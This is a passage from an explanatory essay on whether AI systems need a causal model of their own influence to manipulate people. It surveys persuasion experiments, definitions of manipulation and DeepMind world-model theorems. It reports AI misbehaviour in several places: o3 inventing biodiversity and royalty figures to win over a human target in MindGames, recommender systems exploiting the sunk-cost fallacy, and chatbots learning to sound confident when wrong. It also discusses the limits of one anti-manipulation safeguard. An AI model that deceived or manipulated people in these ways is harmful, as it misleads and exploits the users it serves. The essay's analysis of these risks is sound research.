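If records of interventions are what matters, adding more of them to the training data should help, as it did when Gui and Toubia trained a small model on their pricing survey. Ye and colleagues trained a language model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 social science experiments, and tested it on 15 others. Its average error in Cohen's d was 0.22, and it got the direction right for 90.5 per cent of effects, compared with 79 to 83 per cent for the general models. Some of this improvement came from giving the simulated people a realistic spread of answers. But Chiron's effects also correlated more strongly with the real ones (0.87 against 0.54 to 0.70), which a better spread alone would probably not achieve.

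Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training on it brought one model's answers 26 per cent closer to the human distribution in studies it had never seen. Another model, trained on some conditions of a study, came 71 per cent closer in the remaining ones. These scores measure how closely the simulated answers match human answers within each condition. Given Li and Ji's results, the predicted differences between conditions may not have improved as much. The training also made predictions for individuals less accurate, lowering accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent in the first model.

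### When correlations override experiments

A model can have interventional knowledge and still not use it. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition*, using artificial worlds made of numbers. In each of 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes high values of X go with low values of Y, much as wavering did in World A. Small language models were trained from scratch on questions about interventions. They then saw a few records from a world and had to predict Y when X was set to different values.

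| Records the model saw | Right direction | Almost no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Given only observations, the models usually copied the sign of the correlation. That is a reasonable guess, since the correlation pointed the right way in most of the training examples and the records could not show the direction of the effect. The middle row is more worrying, because the model also had experimental results and still reversed the effect in 19 worlds. Doubling the number of experimental records did not help, but the same model mostly got the direction right once the observations were deleted.

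The 41 correct answers probably overstate the models' ability. Raising X also raised Y in every training world, so a model could score well by always answering "up". In a separate test that included negative effects, the models mostly still answered "up". When Xun retrained them on both positive and negative effects, the model trained only on interventions learned to follow the evidence in worlds like its training worlds. The model trained on both kinds of record learned almost nothing from the interventions.

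Xun's models are tiny compared with a commercial chatbot. The largest had just under a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it still reversed 14 of 44 worlds when it saw both kinds of record, against 3 of 50 when it saw only interventions. If large models behave similarly, a phone company's assistant could learn from published trials that calling dissatisfied customers can backfire, then ignore that evidence because the customer's file suggests the opposite. In that case, giving a would-be manipulator more records about its target could make its forecasts worse.

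### From an average effect to one person

Manipulating a particular person requires knowing how that person would respond to a message, not just how it would affect people on average. It may also require finding words that nobody has tested.

A message can work on some people and not on others, as the phone company's calls did. Statisticians call this an interaction. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to try to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects (the average differences) but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

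Models are also weaker at predicting individuals. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI models of particular people, did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured how many people's data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict as well as a language model does from a short profile. The algorithm needed data from about 600 people to match the model on home ownership in an American household survey. It needed only about 20 for hourly wages, which suggests that the model's existing knowledge added very little there.

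These failures may hinder a manipulator less than they seem to. In Stafford's reanalysis, matching an advertisement to a viewer's personality added little beyond the effect of choosing a good advertisement. If that holds more widely, a manipulator who knows the average effects can achieve most of what any written message can. Someone who writes to a million people also does not need to know which of them will respond.

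Predicting the effect of new wording is a separate difficulty. In the vaccine test, GPT-4 chose among existing posts, and Vivalt's study used trials that economists had thought worth running. But a search through thousands of drafts compares texts that differ only slightly. Li and Ji's rewritten interventions come closest to this. A small model could roughly predict how the rewrites changed what people would say, but not what they would do. Stronger models may well do better.

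None of these studies had a model write a new message for a particular person and then compared the model's forecast with what that person did. The conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories don't test this either, because the model could read each reply before it wrote the next message.

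## Whether manipulation needs a causal model of one's own influence

A toddler who has learned that screaming in the supermarket gets her sweets may be exploiting her father's embarrassment at other shoppers' stares without knowing that he is embarrassed. Step (b) of the objection holds that a manipulator must know how likely a response is when the manipulator itself sends the message. If AI systems can do what the toddler does, they could manipulate people without this knowledge, which passive data may not contain, and the objection would be less reassuring than it seems.

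### What counts as manipulation

Whether the toddler is manipulating her father depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition for AI systems might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose an online shop's AI assistant tells a customer that only two coats are left. The assistant has an incentive to hurry her if its training rewards sales. It has intent if it chooses the claim by reasoning or planning about its effect. The influence is covert to the extent that she does not realise how the assistant is trying to change her mind, and it is harmful if she would have been better off without it.

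Incentive concerns the assistant's training, while covertness and harm mostly concern the customer. Only intent concerns how the assistant arrives at its words, so only a definition that requires intent can require the assistant to have a model of its own influence.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) requires a manipulator to have a causal model of their own influence. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. In one example, a person who wants a partner to clean the house lies that a mother is coming to visit, because he expects the lie to get the cleaning done.

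Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention mathematically. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, an agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to turn out better, given its goals and its own model of the world. The expected value of an action a is

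Σ_y P(y | do(a)) × U(y)

where U(y) is how much the agent values the outcome y. To compare mentioning the two coats with saying nothing, the assistant needs an estimate of how likely the customer is to buy in each case. An agent that intends something in this sense therefore has some model of consequences.

The model can be wrong, though, because intent requires beliefs about effects but doesn't require those beliefs to be true. A salesman who hands customers a blue pen because he thinks they sign more readily in blue ink intends to influence them, even if the colour makes no difference.

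Other accounts define manipulation by how the influence works on its target. Susser and colleagues describe one on which manipulation is influence that circumvents a person's reasoning, with subliminal messages as a classic example. Carroll and colleagues discuss Kenton and others' definition for language agents, which leaves out intent and considers, among other things, whether the influence bypassed rational deliberation. On such accounts, the claim about the coats is manipulative if it rushes the customer into deciding without using her own judgement, regardless of why the assistant made it. Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues also cite, takes a middle position: a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of manipulating anybody.

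Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a system whose model of the world is hard to read. But if the definition leaves intent out, a system trying actions at random would count as a manipulator the first time it happened on a covert, harmful action that its training rewards, which seems too lax a standard. *The Reasons that Agents Act (2024)* offers a definition of intention that researchers can test from behaviour, but a definition that works for simple agents may still be hard to apply to a chatbot.

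A customer who buys a coat she didn't want has lost the same amount of money whether or not the shop assistant intended it. The accounts based on what happens to the target are therefore more useful for judging how dangerous a system is. On those accounts, a system can manipulate people through selection, imitation or trial and error, without representing its own influence.

### Selection

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female bee. Male bees try to mate with them and carry pollen from one flower to the next. The orchid has no brain, but it exploits the way a male recognises a mate.

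The information about what attracts bees is in the orchid's genes. Over many generations, mutations slightly changed the scent and shape of the flowers, and the plants that attracted more bees left more seed. Mutations arise regardless of what bees like, so they resemble the coin tosses in World B. Differences in how much seed plants leave therefore tend to reflect the effects of the mutations. Confounding still occurs when a useless gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and gradually separates the two.

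Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, write that mind-reading "is not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", though probably a common one. They are thinking mainly of mind-reading by the victim. For example, a dog draws back its lips before it bites, so other dogs benefit from retreating when they see its teeth. Once they do, a dog can scare off rivals by showing its teeth even when it is not going to bite. Predicting others can therefore make an animal easier to manipulate.

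Software can go through selection too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company which repeatedly retrains and adjusts a recommender system (a program that chooses what users see next) may favour versions that manipulate users over long periods, because those versions earn more. This could happen even if each version is optimised only for a short-term target such as the next click. The causal information is then in the company's decisions about which versions to keep, and nobody there has to know why some versions earn more.

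### Imitation

According to Carroll and colleagues, the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative is to imitate manipulation in its training text. Novels, for example, contain a lot of manipulation, and developers struggle to filter it out because it can be subtle. The people who first used these tactics often learned what worked by trying them on others. A model that copies their words can have the same effect on people without representing why the words work.

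Passive data are enough for this. Let H be everything a human writer knew about the situation, M the message and R the response the writer wanted. An imitator needs only P(M | H), which is how often such a writer sends each message in each situation. If it makes the same choices in the same situations, with the same kinds of people, it succeeds at a rate of

Σ P(H) × P(M | H) × P(R | H, do(M))

summed over all situations and messages. This is also the writer's own success rate. The last factor is the effect of the message, and the imitator never has to estimate it.

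In World A, an imitator that can tell who is wavering and chooses recipients as the campaigner did will get 590 signatures, as she did. If it can't tell who is wavering and sends the message to a random half of each group, it will get 575. Someone who knew the message's effect would send it to everyone and get 650. An imitator can therefore match the people it copies, but it has no reason to depart from their habits when something else would work better. A model can still choose whom to copy, for instance if a user asks it to write like a skilled swindler.

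The argument about human models can get around the objection by appealing to imitation. Even if premise 2 is false, a system that learned from people's writing learned partly from manipulators, so it can predict what a manipulator would write next. It can then write what it predicts, without anyone adding a search through possible messages, so the small change in premise 3 might be just a prompt.

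Copying is less reliable when the imitator knows less than the writer did. A model that copies the friendly dinner note without knowing that the guest had already accepted will also send it to people who declined. Much of the manipulation in training text is also fictional, and a trick that fools a character in a novel may not fool real people.

### Trial and error

The toddler learned by trial and error. A simple program can do the same by keeping a score Q for each message it might send. After each attempt it updates the score of the message it used:

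new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

Suppose the reward is 1 if the person signs a petition and 0 if not, and the step size α is 0.1. If a message has a score of 0.50, a signature raises it to 0.55 and a refusal lowers it to 0.45. If the program picks its messages at random and shrinks α over time, each score settles at the share of people who sign when the program sends that message.

This share is P(Y | do(X)), so the program has interventional knowledge, but it is very narrow. It consists of one score for each message, with no representation of people, reasons or feelings. The program cannot use these scores to work out what would happen if somebody else sent the message, or if the recipient's sister had warned her about it. Other learning methods keep no scores and just make a message more likely after it earns a reward. In both cases, the causal information comes from people's reactions,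 and the program stores it as a tendency to repeat what worked.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system rewarded for keeping users watching. It might steer people into a long video series that they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. The system can exploit this sunk cost fallacy without representing it. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings could teach chatbots to sound authoritative when they are wrong, if raters prefer a confident tone.

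What a system learns by trial and error depends on when it is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot get someone addicted in a single step. If each recommendation is rewarded only for the next click, the system is more likely to learn to favour clickbait than to build up a user's habit over months. Trial and error can also preserve behaviour that has no effect. If a chatbot always puts an emoji after a compliment, a high rating reinforces both, and only varying them separately would show which one mattered.

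These routes limit one proposed safeguard. Carroll and colleagues describe having a system plan with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no influence on, for example, the user's moods or beliefs. A system that chose its words only by planning with this model would have no reason to try to change those moods or beliefs. But a system that had copied manipulative language from its training text could still use it without planning the effect.

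### Persuading a program with hidden beliefs

If a system can influence people without modelling them, how much would a model of the target add? Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In a classic test, a character in a story puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it while she is away, and the participant says where she will look for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes a criticism that such tests of language models measure whether a model can predict what others think or do, but neglect whether it can adapt its own behaviour accordingly.

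*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to measure this second ability. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target knows only five and at first prefers C. Learning two particular facts would make it choose A, but learning everything would make it choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal only some of the facts, and which ones will work depends on what the target knows and values.

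The target in this version was a program that answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but volunteered nothing. It accepted every fact the persuader disclosed, always chose the proposal that best fitted its values, and was unaffected by charm, pressure or repetition. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see from the start the target's knowledge and values, while in the hidden condition the persuader had to ask about them.

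Someone who discloses facts at random rarely wins. Two of the nine facts are needed, two would spoil the result, and five make no difference. After n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of including both necessary facts given that the harmful ones are avoided. The result is highest, at 7.5 per cent, with six disclosures.

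OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent of the revealed games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a more advanced OpenAI model from April 2025, and compared it with the 124 people who had played in the earlier study. o3 won 6 per cent of the hidden games, compared with 29 per cent for people, but 65 per cent of the revealed games, compared with 22 per cent for people.

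In the hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the target's mind and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, so it was more likely to reveal something that counted against its proposal. In one transcript, o3 spent its first three messages praising a proposal before it asked what the target wanted. It said the proposal would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust in them, but the target disliked both effects.

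### Persuading people

The second and third experiments used human targets. In the second, Moore and colleagues gave each target a set of values to act on and paid a bonus for the choice that best fitted those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if o3 and people were equally good at persuading.

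| Target | Target's mind | o3 | People | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | below 0.001 |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | below 0.001 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.10 |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 0.005 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.58 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 0.013 |

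When the target was a person whose mental states were hidden, o3 did far better than chance, but its lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. The 51 and 34 per cent figures come from only 43 and 44 games. o3's lead in the revealed games of the third experiment is also less certain than it looks, because the 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games and the p-value rises to 0.051 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

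Moore and colleagues excluded many games because the target's choice before any discussion did not fit the target's values. This removed 182 games from the second experiment, leaving 184, and 224 from the third, leaving 146. With those games included, o3's lead in the hidden condition becomes significant in the third experiment (corrected p = 0.028) but not in the second. That result is hard to interpret because some of the excluded targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal before the conversation began.

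o3 asked human targets very little. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it asked 0.4 questions per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders. To find out whether its choice of facts explained its success, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program from the first experiment would have chosen after the same conversations. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 per cent of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the persuasion therefore worked in ways that would not have moved the program.

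Some of those ways were harmless. When two proposals fitted the program's values equally well, it kept its first choice, whereas a person might switch to the one the persuader wanted. People also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't have to ask. In the second experiment, targets almost never made a worse choice for themselves than the program would have made for them, and in 19 per cent of games they made a better one. Winning the game is evidence of persuasion, but on its own it doesn't show that o3 manipulated anyone.

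Some of the published transcripts look more like manipulation. In the third experiment, a target discussing ocean energy said she cared most about the health of the oceans. o3 replied that the turbines in its proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent, and later promised coastal towns a 2 per cent royalty. The game specified only whether each proposal would help or harm the oceans and the local economy, so o3 made these figures up. This would count as manipulation on accounts that treat manipulation as trickery. It required little insight into the target, because she had already said what she cared about. Moore and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

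They suggest that o3 may disclose so much because it learned in training that long, informative answers earn rewards, or because it repeats familiar arguments about the topic. The first would be trial and error and the second imitation. Length alone doesn't seem to explain its success, because longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment. That association may be confounded, since a persuader may write more to someone who is resisting.

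### What o3 lacked

Moore and colleagues conclude that people can represent mental states as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 may rely on associations between its observations and the strategies that tend to work. But they acknowledge that their results do not establish this. o3 might have failed in the hidden games because it planned poorly over several steps, lost track of what it had learned, or expected the target to be as helpful as people usually are. The language model that sorted the persuaders' messages for the program also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact.

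o3's success in the revealed games is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of causal knowledge. To win, it had to work out which proposal the target would choose after hearing certain facts and not others, which is a question about an intervention. A simple rule, that targets choose whatever best fits their values, is enough to answer it, but in this game the rule is a correct causal model. What o3 mainly lacked was the habit of finding out what the target thought before it started to argue.

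The experiments with people therefore show that persuasion can succeed without a detailed model of the individual target. But o3 may well have learned in training that confident, specific arguments tend to persuade people, so the experiments do not show that persuasion can succeed without any knowledge of how arguments affect people.

o3 is also an old model by now, and later ones may be better at asking first. The closest test of later models is by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They asked models to produce specific beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects around. To make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for example, a model can let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, completed about 80 per cent of 600 tasks, and was the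 only one of six models to do better than the human participants. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48 per cent.

GPT-5 could therefore plan several steps ahead to change what others believed, so weak planning is less likely to be an obstacle for newer models. But the characters went wherever the model sent them and had no private values to discover, which makes the tasks more like the revealed games than the hidden ones. The results do not show whether GPT-5 would have asked the right questions in MindGames.

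### Whether interacting requires a causal model

Anyone who interacts with people is intervening on them, and one defence of step (b) concludes that they must therefore have a causal model. The argument is that a spectator needs only P(Y | X), but a participant chooses X and so needs P(Y | do(X)). However, having an effect on people, having a reliable effect and being able to explain the effect require different things.

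Having an effect on someone requires no knowledge. Someone who hasn't noticed a nearby chess match may cough and cause a player to lose. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a new AI system with random settings could in principle behave in a highly manipulative way by coincidence.

If a system's outputs reliably have an effect, something must have matched them to what works. For the orchid, this was the success of earlier orchids, and for an imitator it is the experience of earlier manipulators. The toddler matched her own behaviour to her father's reactions. Her rule, "if I scream, I get sweets", could be called a causal model, since it correctly links an action to its result. But if the argument requires only that much, a program that stores one number per message has a causal model too, and an imitator can be effective without one.

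Step (b) is therefore too strong. A system can manipulate people reliably only if causal information has shaped its behaviour, but it need not have worked out that information itself or be able to use it for anything else. If it gets the information by imitating others, passive data can be enough.

GPT-5's ability to describe what others believed was a poor guide to whether it could change those beliefs. Slater and colleagues turned each of their tasks into a set of questions about what the characters would believe. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the false-belief tasks, but it succeeded in 74 of them when it had to produce the beliefs itself. For 62 other tasks, it answered every question correctly and then failed to produce the beliefs.

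An explanation is most useful when circumstances change. If the toddler understood that her father gives in because strangers are watching, she could predict that screaming will work on a bus and fail at home. Otherwise, she has to try screaming in each new place. An imitator has a similar problem in situations that the people it copied never faced. In theorems about when a learner must have a causal model, the answer depends on how many such changes the learner can handle.

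## When a causal model becomes necessary

The toddler might need a causal model to cope with a new babysitter or an empty shop. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can behave intelligently just by reacting to the world, because the world is its own best model. Two theorems from Google DeepMind give conditions under which an agent (any system that chooses actions to achieve something) must have learned how its environment works. Those conditions fit some kinds of influence much better than others.

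### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may be unable to see. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from what the agent can see. Regret, written δ, is the shortfall from the best policy:

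δ = average payoff of the best policy − average payoff of the agent's policy

An intervention then changes the environment. It may set a variable to a fixed value, alter the variable's values by a fixed rule, or be picked at random from several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. She must assess them well from the start, without trying random decisions to see what happens.

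According to the theorem, if an agent's regret stays below δ for every such change, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model includes which variables depend on which, and with what probabilities. It is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regret its errors are at most proportional to the regret, though it may leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

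A small hotel illustrates why coping with change requires causal knowledge. It has one guest a night, and the kitchen must make either tea or coffee before she comes down. The payoff is 1 if she gets the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. Half of past guests slept badly, and 70 per cent of them wanted coffee, compared with 10 per cent of those who slept well.

Builders next door start working at night, so every guest will sleep badly. If bad sleep makes people want coffee, 70 per cent of guests will want it, and the kitchen should make coffee. But perhaps business travellers tend to sleep badly and also drink coffee out of habit. In that case, the noise does not change what anyone wants, so the share who want coffee stays at 40 per cent (half of 70 plus half of 10), and the kitchen should make tea. The hotel's records fit both explanations. If the second is true and the kitchen makes coffee,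 it pleases 40 per cent of guests instead of 60, a regret of 0.2.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that bad sleep really does make people want coffee. An observer who never meets a guest can work out how strong the effect is from the kitchen's choices alone. Let p be the chance that a guest wants coffee if something keeps her awake, P(coffee | do(bad sleep)). The observer asks the kitchen to plan for a gamble. With probability q, the builders keep the guest awake, and with probability 1 − q, the guest is someone who always wants tea. The average payoffs are

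coffee: q × p
tea: q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

When q is low, tea is the better choice. Tea and coffee are equally good when qp = 1 − qp, so p = 1/(2q). If the kitchen switches from tea to coffee at q = 5/7, p must be 0.7.

The observer can do the same for guests who sleep well. Few of them want coffee, so the alternative in the gamble is now a guest who always wants coffee. The kitchen switches from coffee to tea at q = 5/9, so a well-rested guest has a 0.1 chance of wanting coffee. The treatment effect of bad sleep is therefore 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These probabilities come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).

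The observer learns less about p from an imperfect kitchen. If the kitchen's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch to coffee anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer can only place p between 0.67 and 0.74.

The proof repeats this method, working backwards from the payoff. Once the observer knows how sleep affects what guests want, another gamble can reveal how noise affects sleep, and so on for every variable that influences the payoff. The observer can learn all this from the one kind of choice the kitchen makes, including how variables the kitchen may never see affect each other.

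### Influence that the 2024 theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that no single policy is best in all circumstances. If the same flattering message worked best on everyone, whatever happened, a system that influences people could always send it without modelling them at all. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model.

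The theorem's most important condition is that the agent's decision does not change any variable the payoff depends on. The kitchen meets this condition because making coffee does not change what the guest wants. A waiter who tells her the coffee is excellent may change what she wants, so the theorem does not cover him.

This condition excludes effects of the agent's own output. It rules out, for example, a salesman whose payoff is a sale and whose message changes what a customer believes, which affects whether she buys. The theorem does cover a pickpocket on the evening train who profits when commuters fall asleep but does nothing to make them sleepy. If he kept choosing well after changes to the timetable, the heating and the length of the working day, he would have learned what makes commuters doze off. That knowledge could help a manipulator, but it would not include how people respond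 to anything the pickpocket says.

Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent's actions don't affect its environment. They expected that others could remove this condition, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) says the condition restricts the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks". *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

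That extension may still not cover the effects of an agent's own outputs. In their workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows the immediate effects of the agent's decision. In their example, an AI controls a sprinkler and earns a reward for keeping a lawn wet without wasting water. An observer can work out from the AI's choices how the chance of rain depends on the month, but must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the lawn. If the AI were selling insurance, the observer would have to already know how each sales pitch changes a customer's beliefs, and could then work out how those beliefs lead to a purchase. The proof also requires the agent's choices to be perfect. This version of the theorem doesn't prove that an agent that influences people well in all conditions knows what its words do to them, though it presumably does.

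### Goals that take many steps

The later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does concern the effects of an agent's own actions. The paper describes an environment as a set of states, with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For a system that talks to people, a state could be someone's mood and beliefs, and an action could be a message. The probabilities would then describe how the system's messages affect that person's mood and beliefs. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

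The agent in this theorem has to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. A goal can have several steps, such as getting a customer to log in, then to read an offer, then to renew, and it can allow alternative ways to succeed. Let n be the largest number of steps in any goal the agent can handle. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then recover every probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

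√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 30 per cent, the largest possible errors, in percentage points, are:

| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | no useful limit |
| 10 | 23 | 68 |
| 100 | 7 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |

An agent that can pursue goals requiring very many steps must know its environment well, even if it often fails, because small errors in a plan add up.

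The bound is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 1 per cent, an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of up to 100 steps could have an estimate that is off by 1.5 percentage points, so it might not know whether a message works on one person in 100 or on nobody. That difference matters to someone who sends a million emails, because a 1 per cent success rate would mean 10,000 victims.

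The proof again finds the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose an agent phones ten donors who are all in the same state, with a 30 per cent chance of a donation from each call. It can achieve its goal either by getting at most r donations or by getting more than r, and must commit to one at the start. The chance of more than two donations is 62 per cent, and of more than three, 35 per cent. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the chance of a donation is between about 26 and 36 per cent. With 100 calls, the same method narrows the range to 29.6–30.6 per cent. In the proof itself, the agent returns to the same state before each try instead of moving on to a new donor.

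The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Suppose one message gets a reply from 6 per cent of people and another from 4 per cent. An agent that cares only about the immediate reply will always send the first, and would do the same if the figures were 90 and 10 per cent. Its choices show which message is better but not how well either works. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step without its choices revealing useful bounds on any of the probabilities. A recommender system trained only to get the next click is close to this case.

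They also tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound did not apply. The average error in the recovered world model was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

### How well people fit the 2025 theorem

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. People meet none of these conditions fully. Their beliefs are mostly hidden, and o3 did badly when it had to discover what a program in MindGames knew and wanted. Someone who has seen through a trick will also remember it, so the agent cannot try again from the same state. A manipulator with many potential victims can partly get around this, because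 the next victim may be in much the same state as the last one was before the trick.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though the model recovered from random choices is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a similar theorem for agents that do well on average over a set of test goals. This theorem recovers knowledge about doing but not about imagining, the highest of Pearl's levels.

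*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent at only some of the goals, more than one model of the environment can explain its behaviour equally well, so an observer may recover the wrong one. Current AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so their knowledge of how people respond may be just as uneven.

An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new conditions than to pursue new goals. Suppose a sales pitch tends to leave customers both anxious and keen to buy. An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal involving anxiety and buying, without knowing whether the anxiety makes people buy. But if a friend then calms a customer down, the agent does need to know whether anxiety was driving the purchase. If it was, she may now refuse, but if the pitch made her keen for some other reason, she may still buy. Richens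 and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that the 2024 theorem requires strictly more knowledge than theirs.

### What "learned" means

The LessWrong forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the 2024 theorem but makes two criticisms. One is that the agent in the theorem learns directly what has changed, whereas a real agent has to find out through its senses. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that adapts without being told what changed must therefore have learned a causal model too.

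The reply is correct, but it does not help an observer interpret failures. A chatbot might choose the wrong words for a grieving customer because it had no information about the death, even if its model of grief is accurate. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must work out their situation from experience, and points out that any knowledge of the world must then be in their memory.

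The post also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains or uses such a model. The hotel kitchen could have a book of instructions for every possible gamble. An observer could work out from the book that bad sleep gives a guest a 70 per cent chance of wanting coffee, even if that figure appears nowhere in it and the cook has never thought about sleep. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. The post suggests that an observer could question the same person or language model about salt intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover a different model each time.

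Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their theorem, which proves that an agent's policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. "Learned" therefore means that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, even if the agent does no explicit reasoning. For the same reason, neither theorem can show that a system intends to influence anyone, so neither can establish manipulation under definitions that require intent.

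### Narrow and adaptable influence

Influence is narrow when a system repeats a few familiar messages to similar people for an immediate result. A system can do this through habit, imitation or trial and error, and neither theorem gives a reason to expect it to have a causal model. Narrow influence can still do great harm, as when a fraudster sends the same email to millions of people.

Adaptable influence works on unfamiliar people, keeps working when their circumstances change, and can be used to pursue goals that take many steps. A con artist has this kind of influence if he can spend months winning a woman's trust and change his story when her suspicious son moves in. The theorems suggest that a system would need to know a good deal about what affects people, including the effects of its own words, to do this reliably. They do not strictly prove it, because people only roughly meet the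 theorems' conditions.

This supports the objection to the argument about human models, at least for adaptable influence. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new conditions implicitly requires causal discovery. If the training data and any built-in assumptions are compatible with several causal models, no learning method can guarantee low regret after every change. A system trained on a table showing only who received which message and who complied could therefore adapt its influence to new conditions only by luck. Human writing contains far more causal information than such a table, so the same conclusion does not follow for language models.

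The theorems also support the other side, because an accurate world model is useful for any goal in the same environment. An AI tutor that could guide very different pupils through a year of mathematics, and adjust when one loses confidence or another's parents divorce, would have to know how its words affect discouraged, bored and overconfident children. With a different objective, it could use the same knowledge to sell them things or turn them against a teacher, without any further data. Premise 2 would be close to the truth for such a tutor, but because of its skill in dealing with people rather than the accuracy of its forecasts.

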